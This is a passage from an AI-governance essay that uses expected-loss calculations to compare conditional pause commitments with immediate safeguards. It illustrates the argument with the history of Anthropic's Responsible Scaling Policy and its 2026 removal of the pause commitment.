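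In the government's case, suppose the two sides consider letting development proceed and halting it if evaluators find a stated danger sign. As with the test in the previous section, assume that the sign would appear 80% of the time in the dangerous world and 2% of the time in the safe one, and early enough to act on. The expected loss is then

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 if the systems are dangerous

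0.02 × 35 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.7 if they are safe

These losses are smaller than the 40 and 5 from immediate safeguards, so both sides should prefer the promise to safeguards whatever they think of p. By the concerned group's estimate, the promise would reduce the expected loss from 12 to 6.2. By the sceptics' estimate, its expected loss would be only 0.6 higher than that of proceeding.

This calculation assumes that the government keeps its promise. If the government might back out when the sign appears, the concerned group should prefer the promise to immediate safeguards only if they think there is more than about a 58% chance that the government will keep it.

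The parties may also want different things. Suppose campaigners drop their demand for immediate licensing, and in return an AI company promises to pause if a danger sign appears. The company gains 5 from the dropped demand and would lose 20 by pausing, and the campaigners' gains and losses are the reverse. The deal then benefits the company if the sign is less than 25% likely, and the campaigners if it is more likely than that. Both might sign because the company thinks the sign is 1% likely and the campaigners think it is 60% likely. In that case the deal is a bet and fails the no-betting test. A company that expected almost never to have to pause may also have made no plans for doing so.

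Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It kept the less expensive part of the promise, adding protections, at least once. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level that required them.

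On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of the policy without the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead includes recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports, outside review and commitments that relate to competitors. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

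The government's table partly supports this argument. Halting has a loss of only 10 in the dangerous world because it stops the dangerous systems. If one company halts and its competitors carry on, the loss might be 60. Safeguards would then be better than halting in both worlds, and no probability of danger would justify a pause by that company alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and could have made its promise conditional on what they did. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a condition makes a promise easier to keep, but the promise then gives less protection against an industry-wide race.

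According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, given the protections introduced in 2025. The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026, described in the previous section, also shows that a company can slow down without having promised to, though nobody could have relied on that in advance. But the policy was always a voluntary framework that Anthropic could rewrite, and the company had issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. Unlike in a bet where a third party holds the money, nobody outside Anthropic held anything that the company would forfeit by dropping its promise.

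A conditional commitment is more likely to last if an outside body decides whether the sign has appeared and the law, or a contract with a penalty, requires the agreed action. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so lawmakers have a model for writing triggers into law. Before signing, each party should also state how likely it thinks the sign is to appear. If a company says 1% and the campaigners say 60%, they should agree in advance who will pay for the pause and what happens if a competitor refuses to join.
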